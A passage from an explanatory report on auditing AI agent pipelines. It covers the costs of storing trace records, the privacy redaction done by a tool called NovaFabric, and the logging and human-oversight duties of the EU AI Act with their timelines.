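This was final review, but each record linked directly to its source, and it worked very well. The conditions were unusually good because the drawing contained everything the chemists needed, and they appear to be the same four people who had earlier helped establish the correct answers. The program that picked out doubtful reactions rated 11% of the wrong ones as safe, so a reviewer who relies on it will miss those.

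Storage is probably a minor expense. If each run of the cargo-bike pipeline left 50 megabytes of files, a thousand runs would take up 50 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Screenshots and video would take more. Collecting records from many machines at once can be harder. In a test with 314 machines, NovaFabric lost nothing but could accept only about 62 requests a second, and the slowest 1% of requests took almost 27 seconds or more.

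Privacy is a more serious problem, because a complete trace contains everything the agents read. This may include passwords, customers' names and sales figures that a dealer shared in confidence. NovaFabric can remove secrets before sealing a record and add a signed statement that it has done so. After a repair to its rules, it found all 14 kinds of password and access key planted in a test and left nine harmless lookalikes alone. Names and business secrets don't follow such regular patterns, so a program will find them less reliably. Removing too much can also destroy evidence a reviewer needs. A company can reduce the privacy risk by giving the manager only the parts of the trace that are relevant to the claims in the report.

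### Logging and human oversight in EU law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logs and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or mark exams. A pipeline that writes market reports would almost certainly not be high-risk, but the same agents would be if the company used them to choose whom to hire.

The Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The supplier and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection laws, require otherwise. The Act does not require sealed records like NovaFabric's.

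The Act also requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret or reject its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act generally doesn't specify at which step a person should check the work. But for software that identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces, it usually requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

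The original text applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. A company that runs such a system needs to confirm which date applies to it.
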